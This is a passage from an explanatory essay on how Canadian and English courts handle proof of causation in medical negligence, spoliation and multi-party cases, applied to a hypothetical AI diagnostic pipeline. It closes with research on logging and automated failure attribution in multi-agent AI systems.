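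In December 2014 a majority of the Quebec Court of Appeal reversed the trial judge. It held that the inference follows when the doctor's carelessness has undermined the patient's ability to prove causation and the patient has offered at least a little evidence of it. The doctor may then try to rebut it. For the patient's evidence, the judges relied on statistics. According to York University's *Benhaim v. St-Germain*, 78% of lung cancers found by chance, as Émond's was, are at stage I, and 70% of stage I patients are cured. Khoury (2015) called the ruling groundbreaking and a bold departure from established case law, because the court inferred causation from a single statistic.

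The statistic was stronger than the phrase "a little evidence" suggests. Multiplying 78% by 70% gives about 55%, not counting anyone cured at a later stage. Very few people survive lung cancer once it reaches stage IV, so on these figures alone the delay probably caused the death, and St-Germain would not have needed an inference. But the 55% describes a typical patient whose cancer was found by chance, and the defence expert gave evidence that Émond would not have been one of the survivors.

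The Supreme Court restored the trial judge's decision in November 2016, by four votes to three. Justice Wagner wrote for the majority that no rule of law requires the inference. A judge who draws it may treat it as enough to meet the plaintiff's burden, but must first weigh it against all the other evidence, and an appeal court should defer to the result. The lawyer Bain notes that the majority's main objection to the Quebec approach was that a compulsory inference would reverse the burden of proof. That seems right, because if a patient needs very little evidence and the doctor must then rebut the inference, a doctor whose evidence leaves the judge undecided will lose, which Sopinka had refused to allow in 1990.

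Justice Côté dissented, joined by Justice Brown and Chief Justice McLachlin, the only member of the panel who had also sat on *Snell*. In a comment beneath York University's article, the lawyer Cheifetz says the dissent pointed out that the Quebec judges' reading of *Snell* should never have been an issue. He also asks why St-Germain didn't get a new trial, as a plaintiff did in 2012 in *Clements v. Clements* after the trial judge made errors of law. The comparison holds only if the trial judge in Émond's case also made a legal error. The majority thought she hadn't, because she knew she could draw the inference and decided not to.

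### Two newborns with jaundice

Two appeals with very similar facts show how a judge's discretion works. Both involved bilirubin, a yellow substance that forms as red blood cells break down. Newborn livers clear it slowly, so many babies look yellow for a few days. In rare cases it builds up enough to damage the brain, which doctors can usually prevent with light therapy if they test in time.

*Ghiassi v. Singh* (2018), decided by the Ontario Court of Appeal, concerned a nurse who noted at 9 p.m. that a baby looked slightly yellow but did not tell the resident pediatrician. Blood tests the next morning showed a dangerous level of bilirubin, too late to prevent brain damage. The boy has cerebral palsy, hearing loss and impaired vision, according to Giroday's *Court dismisses appeal related to hospital's care of newborn* (2018). Seven doctors settled soon after the trial began, leaving the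 nurse and the hospital as defendants.

The trial judge found that if the nurse had spoken up, treatment would have started at 2:15 a.m. The experts had discussed treatment at 9 p.m. and at midnight, but nobody had testified about 2:15, and there was no blood test from that hour because the nurse had not reported the jaundice. The judge inferred that treatment at 2:15 would still have worked, and the appeal court agreed. As BLG's *Court of Appeal Reinforces Evidentiary Principles of Causation* explains, the hospital had called no expert on causation and never asked the family's expert about 2:15. The court also relied on the principle from the Ontario Court of Appeal's *Goodwin v. Olupona et al* (2013) that defendants should not be able to rely on a lack of evidence caused by their own negligence. That principle could not have supported the inference by itself, but it added support because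 the other evidence pointed the same way. An Ontario judgment of January 2025 cites both rulings for the point that a doctor could not defend himself by relying on a gap in the evidence left by negligently missing medical images.

Kyrcee Hanson-Tasker was born in British Columbia in July 1996, slightly early. Her bilirubin measured 165 micromoles per litre in hospital, below the level for treatment, and she went home. Her family doctor saw her the next day and noted that she was jaundiced, but did not order a test or another visit. A visiting nurse left a message for a second family doctor, who also did nothing effective. When the baby returned to hospital on August 6, her level was 766. She survived with cerebral palsy and impaired hearing, and nobody knows what her bilirubin level was from August 1 to August 5.

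The trial judge found both doctors careless, but the two sides disagreed about the baby's level during the five missing days. The plaintiff's main expert thought it had risen roughly steadily from the first reading to the last, so a test on August 1 or 2 would have led to treatment in time. The defence experts thought the level had been normal until about August 5, when the baby's red blood cells suddenly began to break down for reasons no earlier test could have predicted. If the rise had been steady, the level would have passed 500 by August 3, and the baby would probably have been limp or refusing to feed. But her mother testified that she fed well and was alert until midnight on August 5. The baby's haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells, then fell from 86 to 53 grams per litre in under ten hours, which also suggested a sudden event.

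The trial judge accepted the defence theory and dismissed the claim. In *Hanson-Tasker v. Ewart* (2023), the plaintiff argued before the Court of Appeal for British Columbia that the judge should at least have considered an adverse inference. Justice Fitch replied that the judge evidently knew he could draw one, and that his findings ruled it out. Fitch described the inference as a way to offset the advantage a defendant gains by relying on a gap in the evidence that they created. Fitch distinguished *Ghiassi* because the nurse in that case had offered no expert evidence on causation.

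The doctors in British Columbia won because the judge believed their experts, and because the baby's mother and the hospital laboratory, rather than the doctors, supplied the evidence that filled the gap. *Canadian Tort Law*, a textbook that Fitch quotes, describes a benefit of the threat of an inference, which is that it brings out evidence a defendant might otherwise hold back. Because expert evidence can help defeat the inference, a defendant who can afford good experts also has much less to fear from it than one who can't.

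### An admitted mistake and a likely death

Late cancer diagnosis cases are harder for patients, because an expert can often estimate the cancer's earlier state from a later scan. In *Tripp v. Ross*, a Manitoba doctor began a colonoscopy in January 2018 on a man with rectal bleeding, found polyps, apparently assumed they were the cause, and stopped. The doctor admitted that stopping was negligent, that he would have seen the tumour if he had continued, and that the diagnosis came eight months late. The patient died in February 2022.

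The trial judge awarded $75,000 for the pain and suffering that the delay caused, and nothing for the death. She found that the cancer had probably reached the liver by January 2018, leaving the patient a 30% chance of survival. Carolino (2025), in *Manitoba Court of Appeal rules doctor's negligence didn't cause patient's death*, reports that the defence oncologist based the 30% figure on survival statistics, the type of cancer, the size of the liver tumour found in December 2018 and how fast such cells multiply. The estate argued on appeal that the judge should have drawn an adverse inference because the negligence had affected the estate's ability to prove causation, according to Law360 Canada's *Hospitals and Health Care Facilities* (2025), but the appeal failed in 2025. The outcome resembles *Laferrière*, where the patient's estate also recovered for a lesser harm.

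The family in the invented case would face the same kind of expert, so it would need some evidence about this patient before asking for an inference. Its case starts at 34%, the minimum probability of causation, because the delay killed only 30 of the 88 patients. To raise that above 50%, the family needs a fact nearly twice as likely to be true of those 30 as of the other 58.

Suppose the original scan shows a small tumour, and that small tumours appear in 60% of the 30 patients and 30% of the 58. That is about 18 patients against 17, so the probability rises to 51%. If the evidence were slightly weaker, a judge taking a robust and pragmatic approach could still find for the family, provided the defence had no good answer. With survival statistics alone, the judge would have to infer something that the statistics make unlikely.

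Sometimes a surviving document can fill the gap without the court drawing any inference against the defendant for losing evidence. In *Gumbley v. Vasiliou* (2025), a woman suffered brain damage from lack of oxygen in intensive care after an asthma attack, and there were no records of her oxygen levels for the critical time. The trial judge relied on a note from the on-call specialist to the treating doctor, Vasiliou. It said the patient had needed a breathing tube around midnight. The specialist had been at home when Vasiliou telephoned, so the judge inferred that this information came from her. Ontario's Court of Appeal called that conclusion "virtually inescapable", according to Jordaan (2026), in *Court Of Appeal Addresses Unanticipated Use Of Business Records*.

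This was an ordinary inference about who told whom, and the appeal points Jordaan describes concern hearsay. The inference is still useful for claims about AI pipelines, because each system passes something to the next. If the vendor has no record of how its tool ranked the scan, the hospital's queue or the radiologist's worklist may have one.

### Destroying evidence

The doctors in these cases never created the missing evidence. Canadian courts treat a party much more harshly if it gets rid of evidence to affect a lawsuit, which lawyers call spoliation. The Supreme Court of Canada ruled on spoliation for the first time since 1896 in *SS&C Technologies Canada Corp. v. Bank of New York Mellon Corp* (2026). SS&C sold pricing data to the bank under a contract that barred the bank from sharing it, even with related companies. The bank may have shared it with as many as 65 of them over 17 years.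 In December 2016, SS&C asked the bank to preserve the records showing who had received what. The bank refused, and its systems kept automatically deleting data on two-week and 30-day cycles.

*Spoliation after SS&C Technologies*, by the Canadian law firm Miller Thomson, sets out the test that the judges adopted. The injured party must prove that someone intentionally destroyed, altered or hid evidence, that the evidence was relevant, that a lawsuit was under way or reasonably likely at the time, and that it is reasonable to infer the person did so to affect the lawsuit. The party that destroyed the evidence can try to rebut the presumption that the evidence was unfavourable to it. If it fails, the judge must draw an adverse inference and has discretion only over its content.

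The bank could account for only 44.6% of the data it had received. The trial judge inferred that unauthorised companies had used the rest and that this use was more than trivial, and he awarded US$5,696,850 against a claim of about US$890 million. The Supreme Court unanimously sent the damages back for a new calculation because his inferences were too lenient and added almost nothing to what the evidence already showed. The judge could have inferred, for instance, that each of the 65 companies used all the data it could access. But the Supreme Court refused to make the largest possible award automatic. Blaney McMurtry's *Spoliation* (2026) explains that damages must still rest on facts the court has found.

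A judge must draw the inference when a party destroyed evidence on purpose, and may draw it when a party carelessly failed to create any. People who destroy a record to influence a lawsuit usually have some idea of what is in it, so the destruction is itself evidence that the contents were bad for them. A doctor who forgets to order a test doesn't know what the result would have been. The omission therefore isn't evidence of whether the tumour was curable, and a judge who holds it against the doctor does so for reasons of fairness.

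That is a respectable reason, but it fits awkwardly with the Supreme Court's decision in *Hemmings v. Padmore* (October 2026). Three of the judges wrote that courts must keep the factual question of cause separate from the value judgment about how far liability should extend, according to *The dustbin of history?* (Plaxton, 2026). Silence is a different case, because if a hospital could easily call an expert on causation and doesn't, a judge can reasonably suspect that the expert would not have helped it. This may be the best explanation of *Ghiassi*.

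Hendry (2026), in *How SS&C changes the evidentiary balance in medical malpractice*, points out that the Court did not decide whether careless loss of evidence can count as spoliation. She notes that gaps and incomplete notes in patients' records are far more common than deliberate destruction. Carlo Panaro, the malpractice lawyer she interviewed, thinks the ruling could still shift the evidentiary balance, because hospitals and doctors hold nearly all the records from the time of treatment.

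### The vendor's missing logs

Suppose the vendor of the triage tool in the invented case kept a log, an automatic, time-stamped record of what the tool received, did and produced. The family's lawyer writes to ask for the log, but the vendor still lets its monthly deletion erase it. That looks like the bank's conduct, so the court would probably have to presume that the log was unfavourable to the vendor. The family should then bring an expert to explain what such a log normally contains, so that the judge can make a specific finding, for example that the tool had flagged the scan as unreadable and the vendor's software ranked it low anyway.

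But the timing would probably defeat this argument. Doctors found the cancer nine months after the scan. On a 30-day cycle, the vendor would have deleted the log about eight months before anyone knew there was a reason to sue. It could truthfully say that no lawsuit was in prospect at the time and that it deleted every customer's logs on the same schedule. The family would then have to persuade a court to extend spoliation to careless destruction, or to apply the *Goodwin* principle on the ground that no reasonable maker of a cancer-triage tool would delete its logs after a month.

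A vendor that never kept logs has nothing to destroy, so the family would have to rely on *Snell* and *Goodwin* from the start. Those cases don't fit perfectly, because the nurse's failure to report the jaundice both delayed the treatment and prevented the test, whereas a missing log never made a patient sicker. A court would also have to decide that the vendor owed patients a duty to keep records, which is easier to say of a hospital that keeps charts as part of caring for people. A statute requiring logs would help. Without one, a vendor that recorded nothing is in a better legal position than one that deleted its records after the lawyer's letter.

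The vendor is not entirely safe, though, because it still has the tool and its own test results, and it can run the tool on the scan again if the hospital kept it. Lord Mansfield's maxim therefore applies well to the vendor. If it offers no evidence about why the scan ranked low, the judge may accept even modest evidence from the family. If it brings a credible expert and good test results, it will probably avoid the inference, as the doctors in British Columbia did.

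Even a very harsh inference about the log would fill only part of the gap in the evidence. On the error rates supposed earlier, there was a 60% chance that the vendor's carelessness caused the low ranking and about a 20% chance that it caused the death, assuming that a correct ranking would have led to prompt treatment. If the judge presumes the log would have proved that the carelessness caused the low ranking, the first chance rises to 100% and the second to 34%. The log never held any information about whether the cancer was curable, so its absence doesn't justify a higher figure. The presumption also applies only against the party that destroyed the evidence, so the hospital, the radiologist and the other two firms could still argue that the vendor's log would have cleared them.

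## What happens when several parties were careless and nobody can tell which one did the damage?

An adverse inference against one party doesn't stop the others from blaming it. In the invented case, the vendor, the radiologist and the assistant's maker can each argue that the others' failures would have delayed treatment anyway. If a court accepted all these arguments, the family would lose because several parties had been careless instead of one. Canadian judges first dealt with this problem after a hunting accident.

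### Two shots near Quinsam Lake

On 11 September 1948, Robert Lewis was hunting on Vancouver Island. David Cook and a man named Akenhead were hunting nearby with a dog. When the dog pointed, one of Lewis's companions shouted a warning and gestured at the trees where Lewis was, but Cook thought the companion was pointing at the dog. Several grouse flew up, and Cook and Akenhead fired at different birds at almost the same moment. Shotgun pellets hit Lewis in the face and he lost an eye.

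In *Cook v. Lewis* (1951), each man denied firing towards the trees. The jury decided that one of them had shot Lewis but could not say which, and it found that neither had been careless, so the trial judge dismissed the claim. The appeal court held that the finding on carelessness could not stand and that Lewis should have a new trial, and four of the five judges in the Supreme Court of Canada agreed.

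The judges relaxed the rules of proof for two different reasons. Justice Cartwright, writing for himself and two colleagues, accepted that a plaintiff who can prove only that one of two people injured him ordinarily loses against both. But he thought both hunters should be liable if the jury could not decide which of them shot Lewis because both had fired carelessly in his direction. Justice Rand thought that a careless hunter who knows others are shooting nearby commits a second wrong when his shot mixes with theirs, because he has "destroyed the victim's power of proof". Rand would therefore have made any careless hunter prove that his shot did no harm, even if the other hunter had taken proper care.

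The Supreme Court of California reached a similar result in *Summers v. Tice*. Two men shooting at quail both fired towards Charles Summers, and pellets hit him in the eye and lip. The court required each man to prove that he was not responsible, and held both liable because neither could.

Rand's version would reach further into an AI pipeline than any rule Canadian courts now apply. A vendor that passes unrecorded rankings into a chain of other systems that keep no records has also mixed its effects with theirs, so on his reasoning it would have to prove that a careless ranking made no difference, even if every other party had been careful. The Supreme Court later adopted a narrower rule.

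### What "impossible to prove" means

A rule called material contribution to risk makes a careless party liable for raising a risk, without proof that it caused the harm. In *Resurfice Corp. v. Hanke* (2007), an ice rink worker poured water into the gasoline tank of a resurfacing machine and was badly burned in the explosion. He sued the manufacturer and the distributor for making the gasoline and water tanks easy to confuse, and lost on the ordinary but-for test. The judges added that a plaintiff might succeed without meeting that test if the defendant had exposed him to an unreasonable risk and proof was "impossible" for reasons outside the plaintiff's control, such as the current limits of scientific knowledge. A trial judge in British Columbia soon relied on that idea.

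In August 2004, Joan Clements was riding behind her husband Joseph on a motorcycle to their daughter's home in Alberta. The road was wet and the bike was about 100 pounds overloaded. Joseph sped up to at least 120 km/h in a 100 km/h zone to pass a car. A nail that he didn't know about fell out of the rear tire, the tire deflated, and the bike wobbled and crashed. Joan suffered a severe brain injury and sued him. Nobody disputed that he had been careless, but his expert testified that the punctured tire would have caused the crash anyway.

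The trial judge rejected the expert's opinion, partly because the expert had assumed much less speed and weight than the evidence showed. But he also thought that Joan could not meet the but-for test, because no accident model could show at what lower speed and weight her husband Joseph would have regained control. The judge held Joseph liable for materially contributing to the injury.

In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Clements v. Clements* (2012), seven of the nine judges said that the trial judge had made two mistakes. First, he required scientific precision. The Court had already held in *Snell* that the but-for test does not need it, so he could have inferred the cause by common sense. The motorcycle's manual warned that high speed makes other stability problems worse. Second, he used the material-contribution rule in a case with only one careless party. The majority ordered a new trial.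 Justices LeBel and Rothstein would have dismissed the claim, because nobody had offered evidence of even the approximate speed and weight at which the driver, Joseph Clements, could have regained control.

Chief Justice McLachlin, writing for the majority, rejected several meanings of "impossible". It couldn't mean logically impossible, because ballistics tests might have identified the gun that injured Lewis. It also couldn't mean that the available facts were too thin, because any plaintiff with a difficult case could then claim that proof was impossible, and the burden of proof would disappear. She thought scientific uncertainty, the example given in *Resurfice*, was open to the same objection. The law doesn't demand scientific proof, so the lack of it doesn't excuse a plaintiff from the ordinary test.

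She took the answer from *Cook* and the British asbestos cases, where proof failed because each careless party could blame another. A plaintiff can therefore use the exception only on two conditions:

1. She proves that her loss would not have happened but for the negligence of two or more parties, each of whom may in fact have caused it.
2. Through no fault of her own, she cannot show that any one of them was the but-for cause, because each can point to another.

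The first condition excludes injuries that may have been nobody's fault. If the plaintiff meets both conditions, the court has found that the careless parties as a group caused the harm, and only the link to each party is unproven. McLachlin called this rule and the but-for test "two different beasts". She insisted that the rule is a policy about who should pay and doesn't prove what any one party did.

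The Supreme Court of Canada also acknowledged that it had never applied the rule. In *Cook* it had shifted the burden of proof, and it had decided the later cases, including *Resurfice*, on the but-for test. McLachlin described *Cook*, the Court's best example of the rule, as a case in which both hunters were held liable, but the 1951 judges had only upheld an order for a new trial.

### Asbestos, and a drug that many companies made

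In *Fairchild v. Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), several employers had carelessly exposed workers to asbestos at different times, and the workers developed mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. A single fibre could have been enough to cause the disease, and nobody could tell which employer was responsible for it. Britain's House of Lords held the employers liable because each had materially increased the risk.

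*Barker v. Corus* (2006) kept the rule but made each employer liable only in proportion to its share of the risk. Within months, Parliament reversed that limit for mesothelioma, so a worker could again collect full damages from one employer.

*Sienkiewicz v. Greif* (2011) involved only one careless employer. The woman might have developed mesothelioma from the traces of asbestos that everyone breathes, and her job had raised her risk by just 18%. By the formula used for the invented case, the probability that the job caused her illness was 0.18/1.18, or about 15%. The UK Supreme Court still held the employer liable for full damages, because it thought earlier rulings bound it to apply the exception in every mesothelioma case. Lady Hale found it hard to believe that a defendant should pay in full when something else had probably caused the illness. McLachlin saw no reason for Canada to follow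 the ruling. The probability of causation in the invented family's case is 34%, more than twice as high, but British courts developed the exception for asbestos cases and have mostly limited it to them.

Judith Sindell said that her cancer came from DES, a hormone that doctors had once given pregnant women, including her mother, to prevent miscarriages. About 200 companies had made it, often to the same formula, and decades later she couldn't tell which one had made her mother's pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court allowed her to sue companies that together had sold a substantial share of the drug. Each would pay the percentage of the award that matched its share of the market, unless it could prove that it hadn't made those pills.

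Dividing liability by market share suits interchangeable products, and the parts of the invented pipeline aren't interchangeable. The family knows which vendor made the triage tool and which firm made the assistant, but doesn't know whether either product contributed to the death. *Sindell* would fit if the hospital had used three competing triage tools and kept no record of which one ranked the scan. Each vendor could then pay according to the share of scans its tool handled, provided the family could prove that all three tools were defective in the same way. The family would still have to prove that the low ranking led to the death.

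### Five careless parties and no award

Canada's leading case on negligence by a medical team is *Sacks v. Ross* (2017), from the Ontario Court of Appeal. Jordan Sacks was 36 when surgeons at Sunnybrook Hospital in Toronto removed a narrowed part of his bowel in 2008. The bowel leaked into his abdomen where it had been rejoined, and staff were slow to discover the leak. By the time treatment began he was in septic shock, and he spent several weeks in a coma and lost both legs, according to Mondaq's *But For… Everyone Else (Not Me!)* (2017). The jury found the hospital, three doctors and a nurse negligent, but he received no damages because of the findings on causation (York University's *Imaginative Reconstruction of Reality*, 2017). His appeal failed, and the Supreme Court of Canada refused to hear a further one (*Sacks v. Ross*).

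The appeal judges recommended that future juries first decide whether the delay caused the injury, and then whether each defendant's carelessness contributed to the delay. If a jury instead starts by asking what would have happened had only the nurse been careful, she can argue that the doctors would have delayed treatment anyway, and each doctor can make the same argument about the others. A jury that has already decided whether the whole delay caused the injury is less likely to be misled by this argument.

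The same court confirmed the principle a year later in *Ghiassi*, the case of the newborn with jaundice. The hospital's side had tried to blame a resident whom the family had not sued. According to BLG, the court ruled that careless parties in a delayed-diagnosis case can't escape liability by blaming another careless party, even one who wasn't sued.

The plaintiff must still show that the delay caused the injury. In *White v. St. Joseph's Hospital* (2019), Ontario's appeal judges accepted that delayed treatment can harm patients but found no evidence linking the delay to Mr. White's injuries, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Courts struggle on causation tests in some malpractice cases*. Blaming the whole team doesn't help a patient who might have been injured even if everyone had been careful.

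### Does the invented pipeline meet the two conditions?

The family fails the first condition because the patient would probably have died of the cancer without anyone's negligence. Even if the family proves that all five parties were careless and together caused the entire nine-month delay, the chance that the delay caused the death is only 34%, or 48% at most. In *Cook*, by contrast, Lewis would certainly have kept his eye if nobody had fired.

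If survival rates were better, the family would still have to deal with errors that were nobody's fault. An AI tool can miss a cancer even if its maker took reasonable care, and a careful radiologist can miss one too. The table shows how likely it must be that carelessness, rather than an innocent error, caused the delay for the combined chance to exceed one half. The late-treatment survival rate stays at 12%.

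| Prompt treatment saves | Minimum chance that the delay caused the death | How sure the family must be that carelessness caused the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 42% | 34% | Even certainty is not enough |
| 62% | 57% | More than 88% |
| 90% | 89% | More than 56% |

With the error rates assumed earlier, the family could be 60% sure that the vendor's carelessness produced the low ranking. If the ranking alone explained the delay, 60% would be enough in the last row of the table but well short in the middle one. A jury that follows the *Sacks* order might never multiply the probabilities, though. It would decide that the delay probably caused the death (57%), then that carelessness probably caused the delay (60%), and find for the family, although the chance that both are true is about 34%. The two-step method therefore favors patients more than its logic strictly allows.

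The family also has to prove fault separately against every party it wants to collect from. It needs evidence of what a reasonable model firm, vendor, hospital, radiologist and assistant maker would each have done. In *Cook*, the same rule of conduct applied to both men, since no careful hunter fires towards a clump of trees with people in it. The case against the model firm is the hardest, because the firm may not have owed the patient a duty of care at all. Under the European Union's new product liability rules, the maker of a defective component is liable without proof of fault.

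The second condition is easier to meet because the parties in a pipeline can readily blame one another, but the party they blame must have been negligent. In the first section's example, prompt treatment saves 90% of patients, but a correct ranking had only an even chance of leading to prompt treatment, so the claim against the vendor failed. Suppose the chance was only even because a careless radiologist might have missed the cancer even at the top of the queue. The vendor is then relying on someone else's negligence, and McLachlin accepted that the exception could cover that situation. If instead any competent radiologist might have missed such a faint shadow, the vendor is relying on bad luck, and the family loses even though the probabilities are the same.

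An opaque model doesn't satisfy either condition by itself. A family that says nobody can know why the tool ranked the scan low is making the argument from scientific uncertainty that McLachlin rejected.

McLachlin did leave open what should happen when a defendant has certainly injured some members of a large group of plaintiffs, but nobody can identify which ones. If a careless threshold at the hospital had delayed treatment for 100 patients like the invented one, the statistics would show that the delay killed at least 30 of them, but not which 30. A hospital that uses one tool on thousands of patients could well produce such a case.

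### What joint liability would add

If the family did meet both conditions, the parties at fault would be jointly and severally liable, so the family could collect the whole $1,000,000 from any one of them. That party would then have to recover the others' shares from them. The judge divides responsibility by degree of fault, but this division doesn't limit what the family can collect from each party.

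Joint liability protects the family when one party can't pay. Suppose a judge assigns 40% of the fault to the assistant's maker, which has gone bankrupt. Under joint liability, the family still receives the full $1,000,000, and the hospital, the vendor and the other solvent parties cover the missing $400,000. If each party paid only its own share, as in *Barker*, the family would receive $600,000.

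Joint liability also spares the family from proving how much each party contributed, which the firms are better placed to argue about among themselves. But a hospital with 10% of the fault may end up paying all the damages. Families would presumably sue hospitals first, because they have insurance and are easy to find.

If every failure in the pipeline was necessary, so that care by any one party would have saved the patient, each careless party is a but-for cause under the ordinary test and is liable for the whole harm without the exception. The exception is for cases where several parts of the pipeline failed and any one failure might have been enough to cause the harm.

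### The British taskforce on AI harms

English judges have had few AI injury cases, but they now have unofficial guidance. On 7 July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-supported group of lawyers chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a legal statement on liability for AI harms (Fountain Court Chambers, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). The statement doesn't bind judges, but the law firms that have summarised it expect it to influence them.

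The taskforce thinks the existing rules are adequate. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) quotes its view that the problems of proving causation in AI cases "are neither more severe nor different in kind" than those elsewhere. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers was less confident about the draft and asked for more on errors without obvious human fault, such as those caused by defects in training data. The taskforce expanded its discussion of causation in the final version, but most of the new material concerns cases in which several parties were at fault. The difficulty the lawyers raised comes from negligence law itself, which ordinarily leaves the victim to bear the loss if nobody was careless.

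HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* explains that the January draft had divided the uncertainty into two kinds. One is a gap in the evidence, because someone destroyed material or never gathered it. For such gaps, the taskforce points to an English rule that a judge reads the claimant's evidence generously, and the defendant's critically, if the defendant's own breach made proof difficult. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, gives the taskforce's example of a developer that should have made sure its system recorded certain inputs but didn't. An Ontario court could reach a similar result through *Goodwin*.

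The other kind of uncertainty comes from the opacity of the AI itself. The taskforce suggests that if it is scientifically impossible to show what a black-box system would have done otherwise, a court might approach causation differently, as the House of Lords did in *Fairchild*. In Canada, McLachlin refused to treat scientific impossibility as a reason to drop the but-for test. An English court could therefore accept an argument about an opaque triage tool that a Canadian court would have to reject.

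The final statement also discusses a separate English doctrine, material contribution to damage, for harms that several wrongdoers produce together. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech, old law part 2*, describe the taskforce's example of two plants, one run by people and the other by an AI system, that carelessly discharge equal amounts of waste into a river and together push the pollution over a threshold. The example as they describe it doesn't quite work, because if neither plant's waste would have crossed the threshold alone, each plant was necessary and both already meet the but-for test. The doctrine is more useful when three plants each discharge 40 units into a river that can absorb 70. Any two are enough to pollute the river, so each plant can truthfully say that the pollution would have happened without it.

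This wouldn't help the hypothetical family, because the doctrine still requires that the wrongdoers together caused the harm, and the cancer would probably have killed the patient anyway. Extending *Fairchild* to opaque AI would help only with the ranking. Doctors' uncertainty about whether this patient's cancer was curable has nothing to do with software, and *Gregg v. Scott* remains an obstacle.

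In the taskforce's view, an NHS hospital trust in England that uses another company's diagnostic tool can't avoid liability by blaming the developer for a defect, because diagnosis is part of the care the trust has promised. The patient can sue the trust and leave it to seek a contribution from the developer. This doesn't change the rules on causation, but it would spare the hypothetical family much of the work of deciding which firm to blame.

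The taskforce expects that experts will sometimes be able to fill gaps in the evidence by experiment. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) describes this as reviewing the prompts and generating different scenarios to test how the AI arrived at its output. The more often this works, the less often *Fairchild* can apply, because it depends on proof being impossible.

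## Can records of an AI pipeline show which part failed?

An expert can rerun the hypothetical patient's scan through the pipeline only if somebody kept the scan, the version of the tool that ranked it, and much else. The evidence therefore depends on choices the firms and the hospital made before the harm about what their systems would record.

### What a useful log holds

A useful log records what each component in a pipeline received, what it produced and which version of it was running. For the triage tool in the invented case, that means the scan file, the score, the threshold the hospital had set that day, and the versions of both the vendor's software and the general model underneath it. Where a component uses another program as a tool, as the assistant should have used the hospital's booking system, the log should include the request, the reply and any error message. It should also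 include the exact messages that pass between components, because nobody can judge the assistant's summary without the report it summarised. Human overrides should be recorded too, because the case against the vendor would look very different if a nurse had moved the scan down the queue by hand.

*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) lists twelve requirements for a record that would let someone later work out which step caused a decision. Several are ordinary bookkeeping, such as noting the order of the steps and which earlier output each step relied on. Others are easier to overlook. The record must include any outside information a component consulted, such as the length of the queue, as it stood at the time. It must also include the source of the randomness in a language model's output, which is trivial to store if the designer plans for it but impossible to add afterwards.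 The list comes from theory, and no firm has yet tried to meet it on a live system.

Mahale also requires either that one party answer for the whole record or that all of them use a shared reference number. In the invented case, the vendor would hold the score, the hospital the queue, the assistant's maker the summary, and the model firm perhaps a trace of the call to its model. Without a common case number, the family's expert would have to match four sets of records by their timestamps. (Whether the law obliges anyone to keep these records or hand them over is a separate question.)

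Even an incomplete log can settle some points. If the hospital's system shows that the radiologist opened the scan within an hour despite its low priority, the ranking probably made no difference, and the vendor can leave the case. If the radiologist's report recommended a repeat scan and the summary omitted the recommendation, the assistant clearly made a mistake.

But a log records only what happened, so it can't show what would have happened otherwise, as the but-for test requires. It can show that the tool ranked the scan low and that nobody booked a follow-up, but not whether a high ranking would have led to a booking. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) makes the same point about AI systems in general, that someone who only reads a finished transcript can't tell a cause of the failure from something that happened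 alongside it. A log also doesn't show whether a reasonable vendor would have built a better tool, or why the model produced that score, which is a question for methods that look inside a model.

### How well can anyone name the failed step by reading?

Failure attribution is the task of identifying which component or step made the decisive error. Researchers mostly study it in teams of AI agents, which are language models that take actions such as searching the web or running code. The failures they study are wrong answers and broken programs, not harms such as missed cancers. Who&When, a 2025 benchmark that later work has followed, contains 184 failed runs by such teams. Human annotators marked the agent responsible for each failure and the step where the decisive error occurred. They counted an error as decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, and chose the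 earliest one if there were several.

Language models then tried to find the same agent and step in the transcript, using three methods. In the first, the model reads the whole transcript at once. In the second, it reads one step at a time and stops when it thinks it has reached the decisive error. In the third, it decides which half of the transcript contains the error, then does the same within that half, and so on. Reading everything at once found the right agent slightly more than half the time, and reading step by step was better at finding the step. Even so, *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) puts the best accuracy for the step at only about 14%.

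Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic on the Who&When transcripts. The models found the right step in 43% to 52% of short runs, which average nine steps, and in 25% to 39% of long runs, which average 29. They named the right agent in 57% to 67% of short runs and 57% to 82% of long ones. The percentages for long runs are all multiples of 1/28, so the test apparently included only 28 of them, and the best model found the right step in 11.

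A method that examines handoffs gets somewhat more out of the same transcripts. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) first estimates which earlier steps each decision relied on, then checks whether the decision used them faithfully. In one example, code correctly finds that Braintree and Honolulu are the birthplaces of American presidents that lie farthest apart. The next agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ends up in the final answer. That answer relied on the code's output, but the error began with the agent that misread it. This approach suits a pipeline that several firms share, because each handoff (scan to score, report to summary) is a place to compare input with output.

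Guo and colleagues report average accuracies of 66.8% for identifying the agent at fault and 57.6% for identifying the step, across five groups containing 1,228 failed runs. The average overstates the method's performance, because it found the step only 31% of the time on the long Who&When runs but 81% of the time on a group in which researchers had planted the errors. The runs with planted errors come from *Who&When Pro*, a 2026 successor that contains 12,326 failures. To create a failure, researchers replay a successful run exactly up to some point and then insert one mistake. This gives a known answer without human judgment, but a planted mistake is probably easier to spot than a natural one.

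Fuller records help a good deal. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs, recording each component's inputs, instructions and outputs, along with the system's design. With all of this, an AI investigator found the right agent 65.9% of the time and the right step 30.3% of the time. With only the outputs, the figures fell to 54% and 17%. Hiding the inputs caused most of the drop for the step. The researchers also judged that developers couldn't reliably trace at least 21% of the original Who&When failures from outputs alone. So a vendor that logs its tool's scores but not the scans makes failures harder to trace.

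Even with a complete transcript, the investigator still named the wrong step seven times in ten. Chen and colleagues used older models than Zheng and colleagues, so accuracy would presumably be higher today. In one of the three systems they studied, the investigator found only 8% of errors in the first third of a run but 52% of those in the last third, probably because early mistakes show up only much later. The triage error in the invented case came at the very beginning.

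### Which step is the "decisive" one?

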